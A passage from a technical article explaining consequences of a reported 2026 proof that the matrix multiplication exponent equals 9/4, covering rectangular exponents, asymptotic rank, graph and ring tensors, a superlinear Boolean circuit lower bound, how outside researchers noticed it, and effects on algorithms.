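The number of operations needed to multiply an n by √n matrix by a √n by n matrix therefore grows with the same exponent as the number of entries in the answer, which is n². The October algorithms had already achieved this, and the lower bound shows that r = 1/2 is the largest r for which it is possible with an inner dimension of n^r. *Faster Deterministic All-Pairs Shortest Paths with Real Edge Weights* (2026), a paper on route-finding in networks, also cites an older result that reached only r ≈ 0.314. For n = 1,000,000, the inner dimension is 1,000 at r = 1/2 and about 76 at the older value.

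At the best spectral point for r ≥ 1/2, the two wires for the indices with n values each have price 1/2 + 1/(4r), and the wire for the index with n^r values has price 1 − 1/(4r²). These are the distances between the tips of a tripod with unequal arms. At r = 1 all three prices are 3/4. As r falls to 1/2, they tend to 1, 1 and 0, which are the prices at a flattening rank, and below 1/2 no spectral point improves on flattening.

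The square exponent alone does not give these lower bounds. The Kronecker product of the tensors for the shapes (1, 1, r), (1, r, 1) and (r, 1, 1) is the tensor for square matrices of size n^(2+r), so 3 · Ψ(1, 1, r) is at least (2 + r) · 9/4. For r = 2 this gives only Ψ ≥ 3, the same bound as flattening, while the true value is 25/8.

Zhou used the rectangular exponents to show that the possible triples of wire prices form a convex set, so the average of any two possible triples is also possible. This answered a question Strassen asked in 1988. The corresponding set for tensors with four or more legs is not convex.

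### The asymptotic rank conjecture

The theorem refutes Strassen's asymptotic rank conjecture, because the tensor of 2 by 2 matrix multiplication has asymptotic rank 2^(9/4) ≈ 4.76, not 4. It also refutes the extended version of the conjecture, which drops the condition that the tensor be tight.

For a tensor with m positions on each leg, the predicted asymptotic rank is m, but that of matrix multiplication is at least m^(9/8). Zhou shows that some other three-legged tensors are harder, with asymptotic rank arbitrarily close to m^(2/√3), about m^1.155, or above it. The best upper bound for all such tensors is about m^1.195.

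The value 2/√3 comes from the flat triangle, which gives no lower bound on ω above 2. In any spectral space, consider all tensors with m positions on each of three legs at fixed sites. Their highest price, taken over all m and measured in units of log₂m, approaches the smallest total distance from the three sites to a common meeting point. Dividing by the price of the common bit gives a lower bound on the exponent of the hardest tensors:

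- On the tripod with arms of length 1, the total distance is 3 and the common bit costs 8/3, so the exponent is 9/8. Matrix multiplication attains it.
- On the flat triangle with sides of length 2, the total distance is 3 · 2/√3 ≈ 3.46 and the common bit costs 3, so the exponent is 2/√3 ≈ 1.155. Matrix multiplication has price 3 in the same units, which gives an exponent of only 1.

The flat triangle thus has room for tensors that cost more than matrix multiplication, but the argument does not write any of them down.

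For tensors with more legs, the natural version of the conjecture predicts that the most balanced flattening gives the exponent of the hardest tensors. With 2m legs of n positions each, that flattening gives n^m. Zhou's survey of the known bounds shows that the prediction is correct for every even number of legs and wrong for every odd number from three on.

### Complete graphs and cycles

The matrix multiplication tensor is a triangle of wires, and similar tensors exist for any graph. Each corner of the graph becomes a leg, and each edge becomes a wire with q values. If every two of the k legs share a wire, the graph is complete and the tensor has asymptotic rank

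q^(k²/4).

For k = 3 this is q^(9/4), the result for matrix multiplication.

The upper bound follows from Zhou's earlier extension of the October constraint to any number of legs. Applied to the vector with all entries 1, the extended constraint requires k² minus four times the sum of all wire prices to be nonnegative, so the sum is at most k²/4.

For even k, flattening gives the same number. Half of the legs label the rows and the other half the columns, and k²/4 wires run between the halves. For odd k = 2m + 1, the best division into two groups cuts only m(m + 1) wires, which is 1/4 too few. Dividing the legs into three blocks of m, m and 1 supplies the missing quarter. If we fix the indices of all wires inside a block, the remaining wires form the tensor for multiplying rectangular matrices of shape (m², m, m), and

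Ψ(m², m, m) = m² + m + 1/4 = k²/4.

With five legs, for example, dividing them into two groups gives a lower bound of 6, and dividing them into three blocks gives 25/4. Wang and colleagues say that they and Pokutta found the lower bound for odd k independently. Christandl, Vrana and Zuiddam had asked whether the exponent of such a tensor is always determined by the largest number of wires that a division into two groups can cut. The triangle is a counterexample, because its largest cut is 2 and its exponent is at least 9/4.

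When the wires form a ring of five legs, the tensor describes the trace of a product of five matrices. Its exponent was known to be at least 4, by flattening, and Zhou had shown that it is at most 25/6 ≈ 4.167. Anand proved that it is exactly 49/12 ≈ 4.083.

The lower bound again uses three blocks. One leg forms a block by itself, and the other four alternate between the remaining two. Three wires run between these two blocks, and one wire runs from each to the single leg. This is the shape (3, 1, 1), for which the formula gives Ψ = 4 + 1/12.

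For the upper bound, Anand used the fact that the distances at any spectral point fit into a CAT(0) space. The five legs have ten distances between them. Let L be the sum of the five that belong to wires, S the sum of the other five, and rᵢ the sum of the four distances from leg i. Anand proved that in a CAT(0) space some leg i satisfies

L + rᵢ ≤ 3S.

The proof moves the points into the plane without changing the five distances in S or shortening the others. It then checks the extreme cases with elementary geometry. To get from this inequality to the exponent, apply the October constraint to the vector with a 2 at leg i and a 3 at the other four legs. The entries add up to 14, so the constraint becomes

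36(L + S) − 12rᵢ ≤ 14² = 196.

By the geometric inequality, the left-hand side is at least 48L. So L is at most 196/48 = 49/12, which matches the lower bound.

Wang and colleagues found the exponents for rings of every length. With an even number of legs m, the exponent is m, because a division into two alternating groups cuts every wire. With an odd number, it is

m − 1 + 1/(4(m − 2)).

This is 9/4 for m = 3, 49/12 for m = 5 and 6.05 for m = 7. Their Lean proof of the odd case builds on OpenAI's Lean code. It covers rings in which all wires have the same number of values, and a written proof covers rings in which the number varies from wire to wire.

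These exponents measure rank, the number of fully separated products with one factor for each matrix, rather than the number of operations needed to compute the trace. A circuit can multiply the first two matrices, store the result, multiply it by the third and so on, which takes about n^(9/4) operations for a ring of any fixed length. Wang and colleagues showed that 9/4 is the exact exponent for circuits on every ring with at least three legs. Rank and circuit size give the same exponent for three-legged tensors such as matrix multiplication, so the two exponents differ only when there are more legs.

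Zhou drew a further consequence about circuits from ω > 2. Consider the product of two sums,

(x₁y₁ + … + x_q y_q)(z₁w₁ + … + z_q w_q).

The product (x·y)(z·w), where the vectors have length q, takes 4q − 1 operations. Its tensor has four legs, with one wire joining x and y and another joining z and w. A second tensor joins y with z and w with x instead. Each has a circuit of size proportional to q, and their Kronecker product is a ring of four legs, which represents the trace of a product of four q × q matrices. Setting one of these matrices to the identity leaves the trace of a product of three, which requires an exponent of at least 9/4. Circuit size therefore doesn't obey the same product rule as rank, because the circuit size of a Kronecker product can exceed the product of the circuit sizes, which here is proportional to q², by more than any constant factor.

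The ring exponents also have a meaning in quantum information, where a wire corresponds to a pair of entangled quantum bits and a common bit corresponds to a GHZ state, an entangled state shared by all parties. Anand's theorem implies that five parties, each acting only on its own part, need about 49/12 GHZ states to make each pentagon of entangled pairs. The conversion need only succeed with some positive probability, and the theorem gives no bound on how small this probability is.

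### A superlinear bound for Boolean circuits

In the Boolean circuits considered here, each gate has at most two inputs, and its output can feed any number of later gates. For problems solvable in polynomial time, the best lower bounds on the number of gates had always been a constant times N, the number of input bits. *A better-than-3n lower bound for the circuit complexity of an explicit function* (Find, Golovnev and colleagues, 2016) raised the record above 3N. According to Zhou, Jiatu Li and Tianqi Yang then raised it to about 3.1N in 2022, and Mishra and Santhanam raised it to about 4N in 2026.

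The bound in OpenAI's theorem on list distinctness exceeds every such constant, but it concerns tensor networks. It can be applied to circuits through the conversion already described, in which small tensors check the gates one by one. In Go Check Yourself, a circuit with s gates becomes a network of at most N + 3s + 2 nodes: s for the gates, up to 2s + 1 to copy bits (one for each bit that a gate or the final test reads), up to N to close the wires of unused inputs, and one to test the answer.

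For a given input, the gates determine every inner bit, so at most one choice of inner bits contributes to the network's sum. No contributions can cancel, and the translation works over every finite field.

Since the network is larger than the circuit by at most a constant factor (apart from a multiple of N), a family of circuits of size proportional to N would give networks that the theorem rules out. In the form that Go Check Yourself proved, every circuit that decides whether 2^w words of 2w bits are all different has more than

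(N · w^η − 3N)/4

gates, where N = 2w · 2^w and w is sufficiently large. Since w is roughly log₂N, the bound grows like N(log N)^η, with the same unknown η as in the network theorem.

The old records are still better at any realistic size. If η were 0.1, the new bound would exceed 4N only when w^η exceeds 19, at w ≈ 6 · 10¹². A list for that w would have 2^w words, far more than anyone could store.

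Zhou notes that an earlier OpenAI paper had already given a superlinear bound for a specific problem. That bound was of order N√(log N), but the problem was in a much harder class, and the bound held only for infinitely many input lengths, not for all large ones. List distinctness is far easier. If gates may read any number of bits, a circuit with a fixed number of layers can solve it by comparing all pairs of words at once.

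### How outsiders found the bound

Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University was the first to see the consequence for circuits, according to WATTBA's *AI-bewijs van OpenAI bevat mogelijk ongemerkt antwoord op vraag uit de jaren* (2026), a Dutch article based on a *New Scientist* story of 4 December. The article dates this to 25 November, the day after OpenAI released the paper. On the same day, Daniel Weis wrote out a full derivation, checked it in Lean, building on OpenAI's code, and put it online. Zhou's paper credits the observation to Weis, while Faisal credits Zamir and Ryan Williams of MIT and does not mention Weis.

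Williams told *New Scientist* that the question had been almost a black hole for research since the early 1970s. Zamir called the OpenAI paper "poorly written, long and obfuscated" and said researchers did not yet understand how the model had arrived at the bound, but was confident it was correct. Zamir was less sure than Faisal that OpenAI had overlooked the result and, according to WATTBA, did not know whether anyone there had seen its importance. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine.

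Go Check Yourself published a Lean proof of the conversion with its audit of 5 December. The proof covers all 16 two-input gates and takes the network bound from OpenAI's code. Another Lean proof constructs a circuit for list distinctness with at most 4N² gates for every w ≥ 1. This shows that circuits can meet the definitions. If none could, any lower bound would be trivially true.

Weis also extended the bound to other problems, including sorting. Comparing neighbours in a sorted list adds only a few gates per input bit, so a linear-size circuit for sorting would give one for distinctness. Zhou proved a bound of the same form for satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values meets a list of conditions. Each condition in Zhou's construction concerns a single variable, such as "variable 5 is true". The conditions conflict only if one requires a variable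 to be true and another requires it to be false, so the instances are easy to solve by sorting.

### The distance to P ≠ NP

One way to prove P ≠ NP would be to show that some problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, needs more gates than any polynomial in N. The new bound exceeds N by only a power of log N. A much larger bound is impossible for list distinctness, because sorting solves it with a number of gates proportional to N log N. Satisfiability is in NP and has a bound of the same form, but a proof of this kind would have to rule out circuits with N², N³ and so on gates.

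Better lower bounds for the same kind of network would not be enough to prove P ≠ NP either. A small network over the two-element field can sum over all candidate solutions of a problem, which tells whether the number of actual solutions is odd or even. Valiant and Vazirani showed in the 1980s that random restrictions reduce the question of whether a solution exists to questions about parity. Every problem in NP therefore has networks of polynomial size. A proof of P ≠ NP would have to use some property of circuits that these more powerful networks lack.

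Even a modest improvement in the circuit bound would be new. Zhou mentions that proving a lower bound of order N log N is an open problem, and the result does not solve it because η is unknown. The result also gives no superlinear lower bound on the running time of an ordinary sequential machine, because the standard way to convert a t-step program into a circuit produces about t log t gates.

Zamir thought the result should nevertheless change expectations. Faisal reports that Zamir told *New Scientist*, as an illustration, that a proof with a 1 percent chance the day before might now have a 5 percent chance, which is still unlikely.

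### Algorithms that use matrix multiplication

Many algorithms use matrix multiplication as a subroutine, so their running times depend on ω. The October algorithms shortened all of these running times in theory. The November theorem shows that nobody can lower them further by finding a better exponent for matrix multiplication.

*A Matrix Lee-Sidford Barrier and Faster Semidefinite Programming* (2026) is a typical case. It gives running times for an optimisation problem over matrices, first for any valid matrix multiplication exponent and then with the bounds ω ≤ 9/4 and Ψ(1, 1, 1/2) = 2. These running times depend only on upper bounds, so they would hold without the November proof. *Faster Deterministic All-Pairs Shortest Paths with Real Edge Weights* also relies on Ψ(1, 1, 1/2) = 2, but it counts every operation on a single bit, while the definition of ω counts an addition as one step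 even when the numbers are very long. Its analysis therefore has to bound the length of the whole numbers in the computation.

Some analyses gave a better running time by assuming that ω = 2. That assumption is now known to be false, so the better time needs a different argument or algorithm.

For some problems the theorem gives a real lower bound. Inverting a matrix is one of them, because inversion can be used to multiply. Let A and B be n by n matrices, and place them in a larger matrix made of nine blocks, where 1 stands for the identity:

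| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | A | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 1 | B |
| Row 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The top right block of the inverse is AB, so a circuit that inverts 3n by 3n matrices also multiplies n by n matrices. (If the circuit divides by a quantity that is zero for matrices of this form, one can expand around a different matrix, as in Strassen's removal of divisions.) Since Strassen's 1969 paper turns fast multiplication into fast inversion, the exponent for inversion is also 9/4.

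Most problems do not contain matrix multiplication in this way, and a faster algorithm for them may avoid it. One example is counting k-cliques, which are sets of k points in a graph that are all connected to each other. For a graph with q points and k divisible by 3, the classical method lists all cliques of size k/3, records in tables which pairs fit together, and uses matrix multiplication to find compatible triples. This takes about q^(ωk/3) steps, or q^(3k/4) with ω = 9/4.

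Researchers had conjectured that this was the best possible time. Zhou recounts that Vassilevska Williams and Zamir refuted the conjecture in 2026 with an algorithm that takes q^((ω/3 − c)k) steps for some constant c > 0 when k is large enough. Their algorithm would have beaten the classical one even if ω had been 2.

For triangles, the case k = 3, the theorem shows that the exponent is exactly 9/4 when each connection carries an arbitrary weight and a circuit must multiply the three weights in each triangle and add the results. It leaves open how fast a program can decide whether a graph contains a triangle. Such a program works with zeros and ones and may use operations other than arithmetic, so the lower bound does not apply to it.
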